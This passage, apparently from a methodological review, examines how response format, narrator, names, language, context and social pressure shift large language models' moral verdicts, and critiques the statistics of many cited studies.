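Huang replies that models nearly always take a side when they answer in their own words. That is weak evidence, because the instructions required them to decide. The results with letters are better evidence. If Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" because it was neutral, it should have chosen the letter that meant "no" just as often, but it did not.

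A further experiment makes neutrality an even less plausible explanation for this model. For three configurations, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with questions about two complementary courses of action, where rejecting one means taking the other. Neutrality gives no reason to answer "no" to both, yet Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias was −0.96, slightly stronger than before. Claude Haiku 4.5's went from −0.74 to −0.94.

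The same change greatly weakened the finding about Luna. Its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13 with the labels A and B, from 0.39 to 0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from 0.38 to 0.07 with 1 and 2. None of the three new values is clearly different from zero. In its yes-or-no answers, the pull toward "no" rose from almost nothing to 0.29. Huang therefore limits the claim about Luna's verdict attachment to questions of approval and opposition. Even with order and labels crossed, the study still needed to try more than one way of reversing the question.

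### A settled opinion hides the bias

A small bias can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy for the model. Huang describes the link between stance and forced answers with two parameters:

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *m* is how far the form of the question shifts the model along the stance scale, and *s* determines how gradually its answer changes as its stance moves from one side to the other. When *s* is small, even a slight leaning produces a nearly certain answer.

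With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2, a model that leans neither way (θ = 0) endorses the act with probability 0.82 under one form and 0.18 under the other, so *b* is about 0.64. If the model strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.996 and 0.92, and *b* is only 0.07. The question shifts the model by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the shift rarely changes the answer. Studies of the same model could therefore find that the response format hardly matters if they use only clear cases, and that it matters a lot if they use hard ones.

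The formula looks like the one for temperature, but *s* measures something else. In two open-weight models whose answer probabilities Huang could read directly, *s* fell by about half when the models reasoned before answering, even though the sampling temperature stayed the same.

Huang tested the formula by fitting it to Haiku 4.5's answers and using it to predict the model's average biases on ten new dilemmas. The predicted bias was −0.44 for the word (actual −0.49) and −0.37 for position (actual −0.32). However, the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position), and for position, reusing the old average would have worked better. The formula explains well why hard cases reveal more bias, but it has not yet been shown to predict reliably how a model will answer a particular dilemma.

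### What reasoning changed

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in some models. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. Luna's verdict attachment fell by almost half at high effort, but its apparent bias stayed about the same, so the yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown the improvement. In GPT-5.4 mini, however, low effort increased both apparent bias and verdict attachment, and at high effort its apparent bias was still larger than with no reasoning.

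A model's average bias can shrink without shrinking on dilemmas where the model favors neither option. Reasoning reduced Haiku 4.5's fitted *m* for the word by 59%, but *s* fell by about as much, so the ratio *m*/*s* moved only from −1.11 to −1.21. When θ is 0, the bias depends only on this ratio, and the formula gives about −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. On this reading, reasoning narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the wording of the answer mattered, but did not reduce the bias on those where Haiku favored neither option.

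The name of a reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how much the model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls. Sonnet 4.6 was allowed 8,000 reasoning tokens and typically used seven. Researchers who compare a model "with" and "without" reasoning should therefore report how many reasoning tokens it used.

### Ratings, forced answers and free text

In the third test, the model names the course of action it would take in its own words, with no labels to prefer. Two judge models from different companies then classified each reply. Both found a definite choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same reply. (These data cover 21 of the 23 configurations, leaving out Haiku 4.5.)

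For each configuration, Huang correlated the stances across dilemmas. The median correlation between free text and ratings was 0.87, as was that between free text and the forced answers with the bias cancelled out. The three formats thus put the dilemmas in much the same order, which suggests that the models had a fairly stable stance that the yes-or-no format could distort. However, a high correlation does not show that the verdicts match. If one format made every act seem 0.3 points more acceptable, the correlation would stay the same, but some verdicts would change from unacceptable to acceptable.

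Huang acknowledges several other limits. The main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas because some models refused to judge two others, both about veterinary cases. In a simulation, the study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, so results close to zero are less reliable than large ones. Contamination may explain part of the agreement between models about the order of the dilemmas, but it matters less for comparisons between forms of the same dilemma, because any familiarity with the story applies to every form.

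The models also changed during the study. Between June and August, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position bias on identical prompts shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while its bias toward "no" stayed at −0.273. The model's name had not changed, and Huang found no notice of an update, so a bias correction estimated in one month may be wrong in a later one.

### Acquiescence

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in people. He tested five models, mostly on questions about legal texts, with prompts such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that in English the models tended to answer "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in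 German or Polish.

His published counts do not support that conclusion. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers should be "yes":

| Model (2025 study, English) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% | +0.20 |
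| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% | −0.02 |

Four of the five models leaned toward "yes", and GPT-4o leaned neither way. The discrepancy comes from Braun's baseline. He compared how often a model answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often it chose the second option, such as "void", in a neutral question. But someone who does not disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so the right comparison is with the first option. GPT-4o answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" 1,476 times, less often than the 2,129 times it chose the first option in the neutral version.

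Braun's data therefore look more like acquiescence than a preference for "no". But they cannot establish acquiescence, because "Yes" always came before "No" in the instructions, and a preference for the first option would produce the same pattern. The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that on logic questions some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

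The phrasing of a request also affects whether models agree with it. Parikh (2026, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether to rent or buy a home, and tested both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. On average, models agreed with 48% of neutral questions ("Is renting the better choice?"), 41% of confident prompts ("Renting is the better choice, right?") and 68% of tentative ones ("Renting is the better choice, maybe?"). In most model families, older models agreed with the confident prompt more often than with the neutral question, while newer models agreed with it less often.

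When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared. In Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, the effect of adding "right?" fell from 16 points to zero, so it probably came from a habit of saying "yes". The newer models' resistance remained. The questions were not moral ones, but one of Parikh's checks matters for moral tests too. A human reader judged that 24 of 47 longer replies beginning with "no" were really refusals or meant "it depends". A one-word "no" may stand for either of these, and crossing will reveal this only if the researcher also lets the model explain itself.

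### The same judgment with a different "yes"

In a follow-up from October 2026, Huang, Lu and Cai (*Same Judgment, Different Yes*) let models explain their answers. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. The models answered "no" to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" about 61% of the time on average, whereas consistent answers would have been "no" half the time. This lean toward "no" appeared in every combination of model and language.

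When letters stood for full statements instead, the models chose the second statement about 55% of the time and the statement containing the word from the question about 58% of the time. Asking whether an act was wrong made them slightly more likely to choose the statement that it was wrong. Newer models thus seem to combine mild acquiescence with a preference for the word "no", and the two would partly cancel out in an ordinary yes-or-no answer.

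The researchers also read many of the yes-or-no replies twice, once by the first word alone and once as a whole sentence. The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" English speakers can agree with such a question by saying either "yes" or "no", and the preferred word varies by language. Read as whole sentences, the replies expressed nearly the same judgments as the models' unrestricted replies, with a typical correlation of 0.94 across stories. A program that scored only the first word would have recorded thousands of changed verdicts where the model had just used "yes" in a different sense.

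## Who tells the story and who appears in it

Researchers often choose the characters and narrator of a moral case without much thought. If a verdict changes because the bystander is "you" instead of "John", or because the victim has a different name, this is an irrelevant-feature effect, meaning that the verdict depends on a detail that should carry no moral weight. But a name or a narrator's voice can also convey information that a careful judge would use, so these effects are harder to interpret than a model's preference for the word "no".

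### "You" or "Jim"

People sometimes judge an act differently when they imagine performing it themselves, which psychologists call the actor-observer bias. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested students and professional philosophers for this bias. In one case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a visitor to a small South American town finds soldiers about to execute twenty villagers. The captain will release the others if the visitor shoots one. Each participant read a version in which the visitor was either "you" or "Jim", then said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

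In the second case, Switch, the question was whether "you" or, in the other version, "John" may throw the switch. Here Tobia and his co-authors tested only philosophers and took the students' figures from an earlier study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz.

| Question | Respondents | Yes, for "you" | Yes, for "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated to shoot one villager? | 40 students | 19% | 53% |
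| Obligated to shoot one villager? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | Students (earlier study) | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Students were more willing to endorse the sacrifice when someone else would carry it out, while philosophers were more willing when they would do it themselves. But the samples were very small. Judging from the percentages, 27 philosophers read about "you" at the switch and 22 read about "John", and one different answer could have made that result non-significant. The same is true of the students' result in the villagers case.

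The difference might be reasonable if philosophers believe their own motives are more trustworthy than a stranger's, because "you" and "Jim" would then stand for people who differ in a morally relevant way. Tobia and colleagues reply that this defence requires showing that philosophers hold this belief and that it is true. A simpler defence, that philosophers set stricter standards for themselves, fits the villagers case but not Switch, where they allowed themselves more than they allowed John.

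### Names and foreign languages

In 2009, Eric Luis Uhlmann and colleagues published a version of Push in which the man on the bridge was called either Tyrone Payton or Chip Ellsworth III. The names suggest a Black man and a white man. Politically liberal participants were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, while the name made no clear difference to conservatives. The experiment cannot show that race alone caused the difference, because "Ellsworth III" also suggests inherited wealth and the people to be rescued changed with the name. Chip would die to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra, and Tyrone would die to save members of the New York Philharmonic.

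Language can affect verdicts too. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to push the man when they read the case in a foreign language, while their verdicts on Switch hardly changed. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reviews several explanations for this foreign-language effect. A foreign language may provoke less emotion, or the effort of reading it may make people think more carefully. A foreign language may also bring to mind fewer of the memories and cultural norms people acquired in their native language.

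### Nearly 3,000 everyday dilemmas

For their 2026 study, van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other people, everyone or no one was at fault, or whether the post gave too little information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post:

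- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant one.
- Two point-of-view versions retold the post without the forum's slang, either in the first person or as a neutral story about "the main person".
- Six persuasion cues added a sentence about blame. The narrator might express guilt, for example, or claim that everyone they had talked to took their side.

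The researchers also changed the judging protocol by asking for an explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to the system message (where developers put standing instructions), or sending the post with no instructions. They counted a verdict as a flip if it differed from the one the model usually gave the original post under the standard protocol.

| Change | Average flip rate | Lowest | Highest |
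|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% | 7.1% (Claude) | 8.2% (DeepSeek) |
| Persuasion cues | 10.8% | 10.0% (Qwen) | 12.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| Point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% (GPT-4.1) | 30.2% (Qwen) |
| Explanation first | 22.8% | 13% (Claude) | 30% (Qwen) |
| Instructions in system message | 22.5% | 11% (Claude) | 39% (GPT-4.1) |
| No instructions | 55.0% | 47% (GPT-4.1) | 69% (Qwen) |

Across the eleven altered versions, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator, who was the person asking.

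Surface edits probably had a small real effect, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they had no more effect than noise. They reason that in 8.3% of cases, three runs of the original post did not all agree. That figure overstates the noise, because when one of the three runs differs, the other two still match the majority. A single new answer to the original post would differ from the majority less often, perhaps 3% to 5% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate of 7.3% was well above even the published noise floor of 3.9%.

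### Why the retelling mattered more

The change of narrator explains only part of the larger effect of point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version kept the narrator and mainly removed the forum's language. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

One likely reason is that the prompt changed along with the story. For the original posts, the models were told to judge a post from the forum using its own labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the retold versions, they received a generic request to analyse an ethical dilemma, with labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Naming the forum may itself make the models more likely to side with the narrator, as the forum's users usually do.

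A retelling also rewrites nearly every sentence, while a surface edit changes only one, so a retelling can alter the facts or the tone in more places. Two reviewers checked 100 altered texts of all kinds. Both judged that every text preserved the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8.

The results for the judging protocols confirm that instructions alone can change verdicts, but the rates of change are not directly comparable with those for altered posts. The protocols were tested on 100 original posts that the researchers selected to make four verdicts equally common. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other people, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a higher share of unstable cases than the full collection.

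Another problem with the 55% rate for posts without instructions is that a model sorted the free-form replies into the five categories, and it agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a validation sample. It agreed with them much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. The tested models were evidently much less likely to condemn when they weren't asked to judge. Verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% under the standard protocol to 9.2% without instructions, and 21% of the replies without instructions gave no verdict.

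Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts only slightly more consistent. The model gave the same verdict on 67.8% of texts under all three protocols with instructions, and on 69.2% when it used extended thinking.

### Is the narrator's voice evidence?

People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out unflattering facts, so a judge may have good reason to treat a first-person account with more suspicion than a neutral one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of such quarrels involve a fact that would count against the narrator. Narrators omit it half the time, and neutral observers omit it 10% of the time. If an account contains no such fact, the probability that one exists is

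0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60) = 25%

when the narrator wrote the account, but only about 6% when an observer did. A careful judge would therefore blame the narrator somewhat more often after a first-person account, even if the stated facts were identical.

This reasoning applies when someone asks a chatbot for advice about a real quarrel, but not to an ordinary vignette, where the researcher stipulates the facts and nobody has anything to hide.

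Some of the models' behaviour resembles a judgment of the narrator's credibility. One narrator asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all posts, assertions of innocence raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Reports that other people disapproved raised it by up to 4.3 points, which may be reasonable because other people's opinions are some evidence of fault.

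The point-of-view results fit a tendency to side with whoever seems to be asking better than they fit suspicion of narrators. If models distrusted self-serving accounts, neutral retellings should mostly have cleared narrators, but 1,852 flips in the point-of-view versions newly blamed the narrator and 1,254 cleared them. These counts are only suggestive because they combine first-person and third-person versions.

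A model's verdict can also depend on whose perspective it takes. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judge dilemmas as an outsider, as the narrator or as the narrator's opponent. For both models, the average score was higher as the narrator than as an outsider, and lower as the opponent. GPT-4o's averages were 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent, and Llama 4 Maverick's were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28.

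*ABHBench* (2026) comes closer to the test with "you" and "Jim". It casts the model as an android that must decide whether to shoot, and compares this with third-person versions that have the same scenario, dialogue and answer labels. Changing the perspective changed the models' decisions, so a model's verdict on what an android should do may not reliably predict what it would choose in the android's place. However, some conditions also changed the instructions, asking for an observer's preference instead of a decision.

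### A man, a woman and a profession

Verdicts can also depend on which character the text mentions first. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Vitali and Banaji gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o experiments that Jack Cao and colleagues had run on people. In the main scenario, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Respondents rate how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement is.

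People tend to condemn Person X even though they use the same kind of statistics. When they estimate whether the man or the woman in a pair is the pilot, they consider that most pilots are men. Vitali and Banaji call this combination Bayesian hypocrisy, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. Both models showed the pattern within a single conversation, and more strongly than people did. Claude gave Person X the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time.

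The charge of hypocrisy is weaker against the models than against people. In a related experiment, the models answered in at least 99% of trials that nurses never perform surgery. If that is true, both the man and the woman must be doctors, and Person X is wrong. People accepted that some nurses perform surgery, so for them the proportion of male doctors still mattered. The models' assumptions therefore support a low accuracy rating, but they don't explain why Claude also rated the statement as unfair as possible.

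A clearer inconsistency appeared when Vitali and Banaji replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, and varied whether the man or the woman came first. In both models, the effect of this order depended heavily on the profession. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares this interaction with the unexplained variation in ratings, its size was 0.285 for Claude, 0.377 for GPT-4o and 0.002 for people. The models' ratings varied less than people's, which inflates this contrast. In the butcher scenario, for example, the standard deviation on a seven-point scale was 0.14 points for Claude and 1.60 for people.

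With the doctor, the order of the characters made no significant difference to either model's ratings. Claude's ratings could hardly have differed, since it gave the lowest rating on all four scales in 99.5% of its answers. A researcher who tested only the doctor would have concluded that the order did not matter.

### The same dilemma in another language

Early multilingual tests found that models' moral choices varied by language. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 dilemmas about self-driving cars in ten languages. The models' ability to answer also varied by language. Across the models tested, 38% of sessions in Arabic contained a blocked or invalid response, compared with 1% in English.

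In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tried to find out where such differences arise. A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese normally also reasons in Chinese, so either the language it reads or the language it reasons in could change its verdict. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on all four combinations of English and Chinese for the dilemma and the reasoning. Changing the language of the dilemma moved the verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and changing the language of the reasoning moved them by 7.2.

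The researchers checked the translations with bilingual readers and repeated the analysis with a different translator, which gave a similar ratio. But their prompt set the reasoning language by telling the model, for example, that it was a native Chinese speaker, so some of the 7.2 points may come from the model playing a Chinese person rather than from the language. Each model also judged each dilemma only once per combination. Because the averages ignore the direction of a change, random shifts raise them instead of cancelling out.

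Neither study shows that models share the human foreign-language effect. A model has no native language in the way a person does, although most were trained on far more English than any other language. Weaker ability in other languages could explain some of the differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages and found that they generally matched human judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese speakers.

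### Building a clean pair

A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the narrator can start with a very short story:

- First person: "I'm a 30-year-old man. I borrowed my sister's car without asking and returned it with an empty tank."
- Third person: "Sam is a 30-year-old man. He borrowed his sister's car without asking and returned it with an empty tank."

Both versions state the driver's age and gender. Both should end with the same question, such as "Was the driver at fault?", and the same answer labels. The researcher can run each version with and without a note before the story stating that the brother and sister have both confirmed the account is accurate and complete.

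Suppose the model blames the first-person driver in 60% of calls and Sam in 45% without the note. If the note reduces the first-person figure to 47% and leaves Sam's at 45%, most of the gap came from doubt about the narrator's honesty. If the gap stays at 15 points, the model is responding to the narration itself.

Changing who appears in a text takes more care when the text is longer. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) created 26 variants of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They used a model to change the pronouns in the seven basic variants, then corrected the errors by hand. Where "he" could refer to either of two people, they named one of them and made the same edit in every variant. They also ran all the sentences of one variant together, so that no model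 received different versions of the same sentence in succession.

Grok 4 Fast, the best-performing of the nine models Fernandes and colleagues tested, favoured sentences about non-binary people and was harshest on plural "you" sentences about men. However, some variants changed more than gender, because Fernandes and colleagues often marked it with phrases such as "as a man". A person who says "I, as a man, deserve a raise" seems to offer being a man as part of the reason, and calling that less fair is not a bias. Mentioning the person's gender separately from the claim would avoid this problem.

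Names can convey age, class, religion and nationality as well as gender and race. Before using a name, a researcher can ask the model in separate stateless calls to guess the person's age, income and country, then choose names for which the guesses match. Using several names for each group and putting each name in every role also helps, so that Tyrone, for example, is the victim in some versions and one of the people to be rescued in others.

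Swapping names within a group gives a baseline. If replacing "Ethan" with another white-sounding name moves approval by an average of 4 points, and a Black-sounding name moves it by 5, most of the apparent racial effect is sensitivity to names. If the Black-sounding name moves approval by 15, race is a much more plausible explanation, provided the names suggest the same class and age.

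## Changes that should matter and rankings that should hold

A model that condemns every act passes any invariance test. Invariance scores therefore mean little without a positive control that measures how sensitive the model's judgments are to relevant changes.

Say a man cuts off an elder's beard to shame him. Changing the elder's name is irrelevant. Changing the purpose, so that the man is giving him a shave, is relevant. A model can respond to the two changes in four ways:

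| | Responds to the purpose | Ignores the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the name | Condemns the shaming and accepts the shave, whatever the elder's name | Condemns both acts, whatever the elder's name |
| Responds to the name | Always accepts the shave, but condemns the shaming only under some names | Condemns both acts under some names and accepts both under others |

An invariance test cannot distinguish between the two models in the top row. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because the top-right and bottom-left models could get the same average even though one overlooks important facts and the other gives weight to unimportant ones.

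Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated story or chat history. Software then scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for the clean and cluttered versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model producing generic lists would look perfectly invariant.

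Their comparison with unrelated cases would expose such a model, because its lists would be equally similar whether or not the cases were related, and the gap would disappear. The smallest gap was about 0.16, so the models did respond to what the cases were about. But unrelated cases differ in almost every word, so a harder test is whether a model's judgment changes when one word changes the morality of an otherwise identical sentence.

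### Small edits, different acts

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues ran that test in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). An earlier study by Danica Dillion and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the originals or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each.

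In their beard case, changing "to shame him" to "to shave him" raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 3.86 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini also gave −3.9 to someone who "ran on the course during the marathon in order to win", a rewording of a case in which the runner took a shortcut.

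| Respondent (2025 study) | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation of own ratings, original and reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

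The models' near-perfect agreement with people on the original scenarios shows little more than that they can tell good acts from bad ones. People rated every original scenario either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A respondent that gave +4 to the 16 good acts and −4 to the 14 bad ones would have correlated with people at 0.99, as well as any of the models did.

People's ratings of the originals correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the reworded versions, so a model that reproduced the original human ratings and ignored every edit would score 0.54 in the reworded column. The two GPT models did no better than that. Llama and Centaur did slightly better. They also changed their ratings more than the GPT models did, but by little more than half as much as people did. Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments made almost no difference.

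People's ratings are not a perfect standard. Some edits barely matter morally, and people's ratings hardly changed when a driver went a second out of their way for a friend instead of an hour. Other edits are easy to miss. People gave a positive rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", presumably because many read it as "across". The models' answers about the marathon and the prisoners are harder to excuse. Contamination may explain why the models kept to the original verdicts. All four models are old, so the result is more useful as a test for newer models than as a description of them.

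### When the context changes

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* made larger changes to 302 MoralChoice scenarios and tested 22 models. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The study added three kinds of context:

- The consequentialist version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
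- The emotional version described the hostages' terrified screams.
- The relational version replaced the hostages with "your family".

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average they responded most to consequences, then to emotion, then to relationships. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the order was reversed, with shifts of 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences.

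Models that agreed more with people about the original scenarios did not necessarily shift their judgments as people did when the context changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35% of the original scenarios, but its shifts under the emotional version correlated with people's at 0.61. Llama-3.1-70B agreed on 45%, but its correlation was −0.12. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 20 scenarios. With that many, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and most of the published ones don't.

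These shifts may not all count as sensitivity in the sense of the two-by-two table. The prospect of further crimes is a new fact that most moral theories would take into account. The screams add little, because anyone would expect hostages to be terrified, so a changed verdict there could equally be a framing effect. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether you may do more for your family than for strangers. The study also had no morally irrelevant additions for comparison, a limitation noted in the paper, so we can't tell how much an extra clause about the weather would have changed the same models' verdicts.

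The researchers then tried to control the shifts in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by steering, or altering the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They recorded these numbers for scenarios with and without the added context and averaged the differences into a vector. Adding the vector while the model answered new scenarios made it respond more to context, and subtracting the vector made it respond less. Steering also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points.

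So the size of the shift can be steered, at least in this model, but it is less clear that the vector represents attention to context. The average gave weight only to scenarios in which the context had made the model more willing to break the rule, so the vector may partly be a general push toward rule-breaking. That would explain why strong subtraction carried the shift past zero, leaving the model less willing to break the rule with the added context than it had originally been without it.

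### Pressure toward better and worse answers

A model should respond to good reasons, but should it change its answer when a user only reports that experts disagree with it? Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They put a note before the question saying that leading experts, or an overwhelming majority of respondents, favoured one option. In some notes this was the option the benchmark counts as correct, and in others it was the other option.

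Kim and Flanigan compared how often helpful notes corrected wrong answers with how often misleading notes overturned right ones. The ratio of the two rates is above 1 if a model yields more readily to pressure in the right direction. These are the averages for the most strongly worded notes:

| Questions (2026 study) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
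| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

They call the moral result directional blindness. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning raised both moral rates to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently of outside opinion lowered both to about 17%. Neither instruction made the models significantly more selective.

On the moral questions, however, the models chose the benchmark's answer 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is what guessing would give. Even GPT-4o chose it only 48.6% of the time. If the benchmark's answers are unrelated to a model's own, then sorting the model's answers into "right" and "wrong" amounts to sorting them at random, and the two rates will come out the same however well the model distinguishes good advice from bad.

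To rule out ambiguous questions, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on those where at least seven of the nine models agreed, and the ratio was 0.94. Their published counts imply that even on these questions, the models matched the benchmark only 51% of the time. The models may have tended to pick the same letter, which would be correct half the time, or converting the questions to two options may have introduced errors in the answers. Either way, the study shows that an unsupported claim about expert or majority opinion can overturn many moral verdicts (from about one in ten for Llama-3.1-70B to two in three for GPT-4o-mini). It does not establish that models yield equally to better and worse advice, because that would require moral questions on which the models beat chance before receiving advice.

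### Three wrongs in a circle

Verdicts on different cases can also conflict. A model might judge that reading a friend's diary is worse than cheating at cards, that cheating at cards is worse than breaking a promise, and that breaking a promise is worse than reading the diary. Each verdict is defensible on its own, but no ranking can contain all three, because reading the diary would have to rank as worse than itself. Judgments are transitive when they contain no such cycle.

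*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models' moral choices for cycles. It used 42 one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity). The researchers divided the descriptions into six blocks by severity, with one violation of each principle per block. Each model compared all 21 pairs in every block, in both orders, and chose the morally worse act. This produced 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, block and order.

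The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, with reasoning turned off, and applied three standards. The loosest is met if one ranking predicts the likelier answer to every pair. A stricter one also requires each of those answers to have a probability of at least 90%. The third is met if the model could be drawing at random from several transitive rankings.

| Model (tested January to April 2026) | One ranking, likelier answer | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
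|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Passing 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. Tossing a coin for each of 21 pairs can produce 2,097,152 patterns, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, form a ranking, so 60 sets of coin tosses would most likely contain no rankings.

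We can also count individual cycles. Three wrongs involve three comparisons, which can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of all triples would be cyclic if the answers were random. Each set contains 35 triples, so 60 sets contain 2,100, of which about 525 would be cyclic by chance. The study's list of violations contains 39. The models' judgments were much more ordered than chance, but a single cycle is enough for a set to fail.

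People seem to do better. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested 28 people, and everyone's choices fitted both the loosest standard and the mixture. Like the models, they did badly when the standard allowed few errors. But the comparison favours people, because that study tested whether each person's choices were statistically compatible with a ranking, which allows for chance variation. The model test used exact probabilities with no such margin, so a model fails if it prefers A to B and B to C with a probability of 51% but A to C with a probability of only 49%.

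### What a ranking is evidence of

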